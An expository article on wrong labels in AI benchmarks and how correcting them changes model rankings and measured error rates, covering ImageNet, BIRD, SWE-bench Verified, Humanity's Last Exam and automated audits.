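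Retraining every design on ImageNot's own images also made it less likely that label errors favoured one of them, because each had the same opportunity to learn those errors. Someone choosing between finished products can't assume this, because only some of the products may have been trained on data labelled like the test set.

Salaudeen and Hardt also had no corrected version of ImageNot. They compared its ranking of models with the ranking from ImageNet, which also has some wrong labels. The low scores on ImageNot reflect both wrong labels and more varied images, and the experiment does not separate the two. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that clean labels may be unnecessary for measuring progress, but caution against extending their result to absolute scores.

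### What a smaller test costs

Cleaning can make a test worse at ranking models if it leaves too few items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much chance affects current leaderboards. When many similar models take the same test, the one that comes first is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

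One of the cases Xu and colleagues studied was SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's cleaned set of 500 coding tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 systems, two tied for first place with 79.2%, and the next had 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew about 270 of the tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems again on each draw. They measured how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test, and scaled that excess to a 500-task test.

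Luck had raised the leaders' scores by an estimated 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed system did so in 26%. The test could not determine the order within a top group of 13 systems. The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

Results were worse on smaller tests. In two benchmarks with 50 tasks each, the estimated inflation was 3.1 and 3.9 points, and in one of them 19 of 81 models shared the top group. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks. To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each test's tasks and scored the winners on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points.

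These estimates account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the answer key. For yes-or-no questions with independent label errors at rate ρ, correcting the labels increases the expected margin between two models by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). Keeping only a share s of the items increases chance variation by a factor of 1/√s. Cleaning therefore improves the ranking only if s is greater than (1 − 2ρ)².

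| Label error rate before cleaning | Measured size of a true five-point lead | Share of items that a fully corrected test must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8 points | 92% |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 81% |
| 10% | 4.0 points | 64% |
| 20% | 3.0 points | 36% |

Deleting only the wrongly labelled items easily meets this standard, but keeping only the items on which all annotators agree may not. In Leonardelli and colleagues' data, all five annotators agreed on just 43% of the tweets. A test restricted to those tweets would rank models better than the full set only if more than about 17% of the original labels had been wrong.

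Some items are more informative than others, although the table treats them all the same. OpenAI kept 500 of the 1,699 coding tasks it reviewed. If all the tasks had been equally useful, dropping the rest would have increased the chance variation in a comparison by more than 80%. The real increase was probably smaller, because some of the discarded tasks were close to impossible, and a task that every system fails doesn't help rank them.

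## Cases where correcting the labels changes the ranking

A noisy test set should still rank two models correctly on average, unless its label errors favour the worse one. Researchers have looked for such errors by correcting the labels of real test sets, scoring the same models again and comparing the rankings. Sometimes the order barely changes, but in one audit from January 2026 the leader dropped to seventh place.

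### The 2021 audit of ten datasets

Northcutt and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind. They took ten of the most cited public datasets and used confident learning to decide which labels people should check. The method, which *Confident Learning* introduced, assumes that label noise is class-dependent. It works in five steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of every class for every item. It must not have trained on the item it is judging, so researchers often use cross-validation.
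2. They set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class on items with that label. If photographs labelled "cheetah" have an average cheetah probability of 0.7, the threshold for cheetahs is 0.7.
3. They count the items that reach each threshold. A photograph labelled "tiger" with a cheetah probability of 0.8 counts as a cheetah that someone labelled as a tiger. If an item reaches several thresholds, only its most probable class counts.
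4. They scale the counts to match the number of items with each published label. The share of items whose published and probable classes differ is the estimate of ρ.
5. They send that share of the items to human reviewers, the most suspicious first.

Separate thresholds matter because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others. A cheetah probability of 0.6 is strong evidence if photographs of cheetahs usually get 0.4, but not if they usually get 0.7.

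Five crowd workers then saw each flagged item beside clear examples of its published class and of the class the classifier predicted. They could choose either class, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

| Dataset | Items | Estimated label error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10,000 | 0.54% |
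| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because crowd workers checked only the items that the method had flagged. To find out how much the method missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, about half of them unflagged. They spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five, and found errors in 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's photographs were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the dataset from about 6%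 to about 20%.

In more than half of the faulty unflagged cases, the published label was right but the picture also showed another class. If these cases are excluded, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels name something the photograph does not show.

### Two rankings of the same 34 models

Northcutt and colleagues then scored 34 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from the PyTorch and Keras software libraries. They used the 1,428 new labels on which workers had agreed and dropped the other 1,488 faulty photographs. The models' ranking hardly changed on this corrected test set.

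The ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 relabelled photographs alone. The table shows six of the models. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have the same basic design, with 18 and 50 layers respectively, and NASNet is a larger, later network.

| Model | Matches old label | Matches new label | Matches neither | Rank on old labels | Rank on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 14.1% | 1 | 29 |
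| Xception | 17.7% | 68.3% | 14.1% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 18.3% | 9 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 12.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 11.1% | 34 | 1 |

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two explanations. Large networks may have enough capacity to learn the annotators' systematic errors, while small ones do not. Or designers may have favoured newer networks because they scored well on the original labels, including the errors. The study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the researchers advise people with noisy data to correct the test labels and to consider smaller models.

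They also estimated how common such photographs would have to be before the overall ranking changed. They simulated the random removal of correctly labelled photographs, so that the relabelled ones made up a growing share, N, of the test. If c is a model's accuracy on the relabelled photographs and b its accuracy on the rest, both measured with corrected labels, then

corrected accuracy = Nc + (1 − N)b.

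Originally mislabeled images start at 2.9% of the test set. When their share reaches 9%, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. Anyone relying on the original labels would still choose ResNet-50, the worse model for those images.

On CIFAR-10, a small network also overtook a larger one after N rose by five points. But workers had agreed on new labels for only 18 of the photographs, so each photograph accounted for 5.6 points of a model's accuracy on them.

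### How much the reversal proves

The 9% figure depends on which ResNet-50 is meant. By the formula, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 tie when ResNet-50's lead on the other photographs equals N/(1 − N) times its deficit on the relabelled ones. At N = 9%, that lead would have to be 0.9 points for the PyTorch version and 1.5 points for the Keras version. PyTorch's ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 by about six points on ordinary ImageNet, so the crossing at 9% apparently involves the Keras version. PyTorch's version would fall behind only if relabelled photographs made up more than 40% of the test.

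The two versions have the same design, yet they ranked 2nd and 28th on the new labels. Capacity can't explain that gap, but differences in training or in how the software prepares images might. Northcutt had earlier tested both libraries, and the results listed in Ecosyste.ms' *benchmarking keras pytorch* show that Keras models were usually less accurate than their published figures. Small models didn't always do well on the new labels either. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small, ranked 32nd and 33rd on both the old labels and the new.

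The reversal is also partly arithmetic. A model's top guess can't match both the old label and the new one, so every match with the old label is a miss on the new. NASNet scored 16.1 points below ResNet-18 on the new labels. Of that gap, 13.1 points came from NASNet matching the old labels more often, and the other 3.0 came from guesses that matched neither. The two rankings on these photographs are therefore nearly the same result rather than two independent ones.

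When Northcutt and colleagues gave each model five guesses, so that it could match both labels, the negative relationship disappeared. They suggest that models overfit to noise mainly in their first guess. But allowing five guesses would also remove the relationship because the two labels would no longer compete for a single guess.

If the new labels are right, a guess that matches the old label is a mistake, and NASNet made more of these mistakes. But even this result is hard to interpret because of how the photographs were chosen. A ResNet-50 flagged a photograph when it predicted a label other than the published one, and its prediction was the only alternative that workers could choose. If the ResNet-50 missed a label error, the photograph never entered the set, even if NASNet predicted the correct label. The procedure therefore left out some cases where a stronger model would have done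 better, and it may have favoured models similar to the ResNet-50.

This can't be the full explanation, since both ResNet-50s in the ranking did worse than ResNet-18 on the new labels. Still, the study is weak evidence that small models are better on noisy data. There is separate evidence that strong classifiers can learn annotators' mistakes. For example, when Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet images, they found that EVA-02 tended to repeat the original wrong labels.

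### Smaller gains on new ImageNet labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, gave annotators a wider choice. They drew candidate labels from six models that differed in design and training. On 256 photographs that experts had labelled, the candidates included 97% of the labels the experts considered right. The researchers kept the published label where all six models agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs for review. Five people judged whether each candidate class was present, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to less reliable annotators. A photograph could have several correct labels, and a model's top guess counted as right if it matched any of them.

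Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues conclude that recent models made part of their progress by learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

Of the ImageNet photographs labelled "desktop computer", 87% also contain a monitor and 78% a keyboard, both of which are ImageNet classes too. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the published one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71% of the time, so it had evidently learned which of several correct labels was likely to be the published one. VGG-16, a much older network, had evidently learned this too, as it matched the published label 60% of the time.

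The smaller gains may also have arisen because the new labels are more lenient, which leaves every model with fewer errors to eliminate. Noisy Student's error rate was 51% lower than ResNet-50's on the old labels and 45% lower on the new ones. By this relative measure, the newer models kept most of their advantage.

Beyer and colleagues list 30 models, and only two neighbouring pairs swapped positions on the new labels. NASNet-large stayed ahead of ResNet-50, by 4.6 points instead of 6.5. At the top of the ranking, however, Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L shrank from 0.83 points to 0.01, or about five photographs, which left the two models practically tied.

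### A leaderboard with half its questions at fault

Errors are much more common in some newer tests. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of systems that turn a question such as "Which school has the most pupils?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For each question, a person wrote a query to serve as the answer key, and a system is marked right if its own query returns the same result.

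An AI agent first ran checks on each published query and reported possible faults. Two researchers independently verified every report, then looked for similar faults elsewhere. They found problems in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from a part of BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL test, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from a harder test called Spider 2.0-Snow. One question was about grades 1 to 12, but its query also counted kindergarten. Another query swapped latitude and longitude. The most common fault in both tests was a misunderstanding of the database, such as failing to remove duplicate rows. About 30% of the faulty BIRD questions were ambiguous, so these counts include more than wrong labels.

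To see whether this affected the ranking, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, the public part that researchers use to compare systems. They corrected 48 of the questions and re-ran 16 openly available agents. Twelve scored higher and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from 7th place to a tie for 1st. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th, while GSR fell from 4th to 13th. Contextual-SQL, the former leader, fell to 7th.

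CHESS gained a point on 12 questions where the researchers changed only the answer query, and on 11 of those its original answer matched the corrected key. In five of the 12, the annotators had left out an instruction to count each entry only once. SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for this task, left out the same instruction on two questions. It earned points on both because its answers matched the annotators' mistake, and it lost them when the key changed.

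That explains only two of the 13 points that SFT CodeS-15B lost on corrected questions, where it also gained nine. It lost another ten of the 13 on questions where Jin and colleagues had also rewritten the wording or the background information. Overall, they changed the answer query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the background information in 17, with some overlap. For six questions, they also changed the data in the database so that a faulty query could no longer produce the right result by luck.

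The fully corrected ranking therefore reflects changes to the inputs as well as to the labels. Jin and colleagues tested this by ranking the agents with human corrections to the answer queries alone. That ranking had a Spearman's correlation of 0.59 with the fully corrected one, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Rewriting unclear questions evidently mattered a great deal. Some agents may be better at guessing what a badly worded question means, a skill that is useful with real customers.

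### Correlations of 0.85 and 0.32

Jin and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two correlations. The agents' ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set of 1,534, which suggests that the sample was reasonably representative. Their rankings on the original and corrected versions of the same 100 questions correlated at only 0.32, so correcting the questions changed the order more than drawing a small sample had.

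With 16 agents, both correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 0.95 for the first and −0.2 to 0.7 for the second. The second is probably lower, but the ranges overlap slightly.

The agents' scores were also close before the corrections. CHESS had 62% in 7th place, and Jin and colleagues' figures imply that MAC-SQL had 58% in 14th. Four questions separated the two, so a small change in score could move an agent several places. Changes in rank therefore exaggerate the effect of the corrections.

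The changes in score are more convincing. On the corrected questions, CHESS gained 26 points and lost four, which is very unlikely to be chance. But 100 questions are too few for us to be confident that CHESS, with 81%, is better than MAC-SQL, with 75%. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence against the old ranking than for the new one.

A larger sample with the same faults would not settle the matter. *SALUS* (2026), an October audit, estimates that 37% of BIRD's whole development set contains errors, and concludes that at this rate the set can't reliably distinguish the top system from the next 20. The official ranking uses a hidden test set, and the two sets give the same order for roughly five in six pairs of its top 30 systems. That agreement doesn't show that the rankings are right, because the hidden labels may contain the same kinds of error, in which case both rankings could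 favour the same wrong systems.

### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

An audit can also find out which models benefit from errors without building a new ranking. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. They gave 114 models 20,986 questions from seven tests. The probability that a model gives the published answer to a question is

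c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one. A hard question with a correct label has a high b, but d is close to 1 because a good enough model will get it right. If the label is wrong, better models match it less often, and d is low.

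Estimates of d were unstable, so Land and Bikel fitted each question with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0. They flagged the 874 questions where d = 0 fitted better. GPT-5.4 compared the published answers with the arguments of several strong models and classified 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or as having no single best answer. Among the questions it did not classify as subjective, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had wrong labels.

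Four of the seven tests measure how well models judge replies. Developers train AI assistants using reward models, which score replies, and they choose a reward model partly by its results on such tests. In one flagged item, the reply labelled as better told a business traveller that women are expected to lead meetings in Japan. The rejected reply gave sensible advice about punctuality and titles.

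Most reward models rejected such labels more often than they accepted them, agreeing with 38% on average. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78%. Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the RewardBench 2 questions they analysed. If the same rates of agreement hold there, this model would earn about four points more than its peers from the flagged questions, whose labels are mostly wrong or debatable.

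One possible cause is contamination, meaning that test questions or their sources leaked into the model's training data. Skywork trained the model on 40 million pairs of replies from the kind of public collections that also supply these tests. Skywork may instead have tuned it too closely to the tests. Land and Bikel could not check because the training data for this version is not public. They found no similar effect on factual questions.

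The method treats disagreement among strong models as a sign of a wrong label, so a model that was right when the others shared a misconception would appear to have learned errors. GPT-5.4's verdicts could reflect the same misconception. Human review of the top flagged items confirmed many of the faults but found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when the question had no clear answer. Land and Bikel did not publish a corrected leaderboard, so we don't know how many places the Skywork model would lose.

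### When a ranking survives correction

A simple formula shows why ImageNet's order held while BIRD's did not. Let κ be the share of items whose labels change, and let g be a model's accuracy on those items with the new labels minus its accuracy on them with the old. If model A leads model B, correction changes A's lead by

κ(g_A − g_B).

Correcting the labels reverses the order of two models only if the trailing model gains on the leader by more than the leader's original lead. On ImageNet, 2.9% of the labels were corrected. Of the 34 models, NASNet and ResNet-18 differed most in how much they gained on the corrected images, at 46.7 and 75.9 points. Because so few labels changed, NASNet's overall lead of about 11 points shrank by less than one point. On the BIRD sample, 48% of the questions changed. CHESS gained 19 points overall and SFT CodeS-15B lost four, which shifted the difference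 between them by 23 points.

Even a high label error rate leaves the ranking unchanged if correcting the labels raises every model's score equally. The ranking can change when some models reproduce more of the label errors than others. A model's overall score can hide this effect because gains and losses may cancel. In Guo's study of ImageNet-Hard, when the scoring no longer gave credit for classes absent from the picture, the best of 103 models had 26% of its original errors marked correct and 13% of its original successes marked wrong. Its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but the accuracy of another model with the same original score could have changed much more.

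*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, warns that a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order of systems within a point of each other. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong. Correcting them erases a one-point lead if the leader's answers matched 60% of the wrong labels and its rival's matched 43%. The order is less likely to change when models are further apart or share the same errors. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether image generators get facts right, reviewers corrected an AI judge's mistakes in scoring five generators, and none moved by more than one place.

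Xu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified that the choice of questions alone can move a leading model several places in the ranking. A move of a few places after relabelling therefore does not prove that the old labels caused it, unless the same items and answers are scored both times.

Confirming the new ranking also requires enough test questions. If exactly one of two systems answers correctly on a fifth of the questions, confirming a six-point lead, such as CHESS's over MAC-SQL, takes about 220 questions with trusted labels, and confirming a one-point lead takes about 8,000.

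## Wrong labels that hide a model's real failures

Even when wrong labels leave a ranking intact, they can hide how often models fail, especially when the models are nearly perfect. Suppose 3% of a test's items are so faulty that no model can get them right. If model A's measured error rate is 5% and model B's is 4%, B seems to make 20% fewer mistakes. But the faulty items account for three percentage points of each rate. On the sound items, A fails about 2% of the time and B about 1%, so B makes about 50% fewer mistakes. Over a million similar requests, A would fail about 20,000 times and B about 10,000.

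If f is the share of faulty items and e is a model's error rate on the sound ones, then

measured error rate = f + (1 − f)e.

When models fail often, the share of faulty items makes little difference to a comparison between them. If 3% of items are faulty, measured error rates of 50% and 40% correspond to true rates of 48.5% and 38.1%, and the ratio between them hardly changes. As the true error rate approaches zero, faulty items account for nearly all the measured errors. Developers may then assume that every measured error comes from a faulty item and stop using the test.

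### Fifteen older tests without the faulty questions

Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption. They sampled questions from 15 older tests, most of which developers had largely abandoned once scores levelled off, often at 90% to 95%, and built what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They reread every question that any of several leading models missed, corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. For the reading tests, they also listed every acceptable answer, so that "five" and "5" both counted.

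| Test | Questions sampled | Removed | Relabelled | Share of models' errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 174 | 3 | 3 | 89% |
| SVAMP (school word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
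| MMLU (high-school maths) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| Logical Deduction | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Object Counting | 200 | 9 | 0 | 24% |
| Navigate (following directions) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| HotPotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
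| VQA v2.0 (questions about images) | 600 | 352 | not counted | not calculated |

The figure for questions removed from VQA probably includes some sound ones, because Vendrow and colleagues sampled images in pairs and dropped both if either was ambiguous. They also removed a third of the questions in SQuAD2.0. That dataset includes questions that the passage can't answer, to test whether models decline to guess. Workers wrote some of these by altering ordinary questions, which produced questions such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

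Vendrow and colleagues put GSM8K's fault rate at 5% in their introduction, but their table lists 27 faulty questions out of 300, which is 9%. They do not explain the 5% figure. The 9% figure fits better with their finding that GSM8K's fault rate exceeded the error rates of leading models, which were about 5%.

The average model made 10.1 errors on the original GSM8K questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set. So it lost a point on only about five of the 27 faulty questions. On the other 22 its answer matched the key, perhaps because it read an ambiguous question the way the author intended. Someone therefore has to read the failures to find the real error rate, because we can't just subtract the fault rate as in the example with models A and B. Here that would mean subtracting 9% from a measured error rate of 3.4%, which gives a negative number.

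Vendrow and colleagues found that faulty questions had caused most of the errors in eight of the 14 tests for which they could calculate a share. But about half of the errors on GSM8K were the models' own mistakes, as were 90% of those on Winograd. None of the 24 model versions they tested had a perfect score on any of the four tests in the next table. The last column averages the error rates for five kinds of task, leaving out images.

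| Model | GSM8K errors (of 274) | High-school maths errors (of 268) | SQuAD2.0 errors (of 164) | Winograd errors (of 195) | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October | 3 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1.64% |
| GPT-4o, August | 4 | 22 | 9 | 10 | 2.40% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 2 | 35 | 14 | 3.18% |
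| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 6 | 7 | 22 | 3.55% |
| Mistral Small | 19 | 62 | 21 | 39 | 11.09% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash made twice as many errors as GPT-4o on the cleaned GSM8K questions. If each model had also lost the average five points on faulty questions, their measured error rates would have been 4.3% and 3.0%, which look much closer. The error counts are small, so the difference could also be due to chance.

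Some of the real failures were systematic. After reading one wrong answer on DROP, Vendrow and colleagues wrote more questions of the same form, asking which of two events happened second. Three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, sometimes right after working out the correct order. Another model, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number. Asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 pupils would need, it correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A developer who dismissed the last few errors as label noise would have missed both patterns.

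A model that makes no errors on 100 platinum questions could still fail up to about 3% of the time. Some faulty questions probably remain among those on which every model matched the key. But the corrections seem reliable. An independent expert review covered 100 of the same high-school maths questions, and the two reviews differed on only one, where the other team's expert had accidentally changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025, so we can't tell from their counts which of these failures persist in the models of late 2026.

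### Keeping only the questions that models fail

When a test becomes too easy, its makers can write new questions and keep only the ones that current models fail. As Guo's study of ImageNet showed, this raises the share of faulty questions, and the effect grows as models improve.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and a model matches a wrong key 5% of the time. It is then marked wrong on about 48 of those 50 questions. If it solves 80% of the other 950, it fails 190 of them, so 20% of all the questions it fails have wrong keys. If it solves 95%, it fails only about 48 of them, and the share with wrong keys rises to half. At 99%, the share is 83%. The number of wrong keys is the same in all three cases, so the share rises only because the model is better.

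If ρ is the share of wrong keys, s the models' accuracy on sound questions and m the rate at which they match wrong keys, then

share of wrong keys among failed questions = ρ(1 − m)/(ρ(1 − m) + (1 − ρ)(1 − s)).

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. Human reviewers then assessed the question, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes.

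FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, was the first to report how many answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of Earth's noble gases leave it out.

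In response, the test's makers, Phan and colleagues, ran their own check and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole test. The 18% rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's figure may therefore come from how many people had to object to flag a question.

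*HLE-Verified*, by researchers at Alibaba, covers all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times to help reviewers find likely faults. Two separate teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and a third group chose between the proposed repairs. Only about a quarter of the questions passed unchanged, but the rest don't necessarily have wrong keys. The reviewers left many undecided, and some repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring.

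The researchers scored seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. In the table, "changed questions" are those where the reviewers altered the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
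| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that the reviewers changed the question or answer in about 26% of the text-only questions.

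Gemini 3 Pro failed 81% of the changed questions in their original form and, judging by its overall score, about 52% of the others. In a new test built from only the questions it failed, the share of faulty ones would rise from 26% to 35%.

Selection may also explain why GPT-5.2 solved 52.5% of the repaired questions, compared with about 40% of the rest. Some of the repaired questions may have entered the exam only because models gave the right answer and the key was wrong. But models also helped to propose the repairs, which could have pulled the new keys towards models' answers, and the undecided questions, many of which may be faulty, probably lowered scores on the rest. Without an audit of the questions that models solved and the makers rejected, we can't measure how much selection raised the error rate. Short reviews and very difficult subjects would have produced many errors anyway.

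Some corrections are also debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The task was to give the expected share of accepted drafts when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two jobs. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory.

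Wrong answer keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a confident, correct answer counts as a confident mistake when the key is wrong. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

### When the label is a program

Tests of AI agents rarely have a simple answer key. A test script checks whether an agent has repaired some software by running the repaired program, and a reference program checks a tax calculation by working out the correct amount. A fault in the script or the reference program has the same effect as a wrong label.

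SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI had cleaned in 2024, still had many such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

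In 49 of them, the script required details that a good repair didn't need. One script looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 26, the script checked for things the description had left out. One script tested repairs for three bugs when its description covered only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

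These faults made the scores less informative. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the small gain was due to the models or the tasks. If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible and the rest are sound, a perfect agent scores 83.6%, and one that scores 80.9% fails only about 3% of the sound tasks.

But a model that has seen the answers can solve some of the "impossible" tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the script required but the description omitted, and the software version that introduced it. If an agent with a score of 80.9% had solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks in this way, it would be failing 11% of the sound ones. The same score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3% or 11%, depending on how many faulty tasks the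 agent solved from memory.

OpenAI also asked GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less evidence of memorised answers. The research group Epoch AI now marks the test as flawed on *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where it reports results from its own runs.

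The second review covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find scripts that accept bad repairs and so directly hide a model's failures. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a separate study by Yu and colleagues looked for such scripts and found inadequate ones in 5.2% of the tasks.

### An automated audit of 168 tests

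Wang and colleagues used an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults on a much larger scale. It read the instructions, software and grading method for 34,285 tasks from 168 tests, covering both ordinary question sets and tests of agents. It reported that 25.7% of the tasks had at least one major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) and highest in medicine (41.5%) and AI safety (42.2%). Half of the faults in the safety tests concerned grading, which often relies on AI judges or long lists of criteria.

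People reviewed 56 of the major faults, drawn from 12 leading tests, and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that rate holds elsewhere, the share of tasks with a major fault is closer to 19%. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had independently proposed to repair.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. Part of the increase could come from removing tasks that were merely hard, since the agent could see which attempts had failed in this part of the audit. This probably explains only a small part of the increase on SWE-bench Verified, because human reviewers fully confirmed 23 of the 25 major faults they checked. The changes in ranking are weaker evidence, since removing any large group of tasks can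 reorder models with similar scores.

### Graders that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine tests in which a model applies written rules to a case. They corrected the grading for three of these tests and rescored the same answers from three models, so any change in score came from the grading alone.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
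|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, right answers of 300 | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
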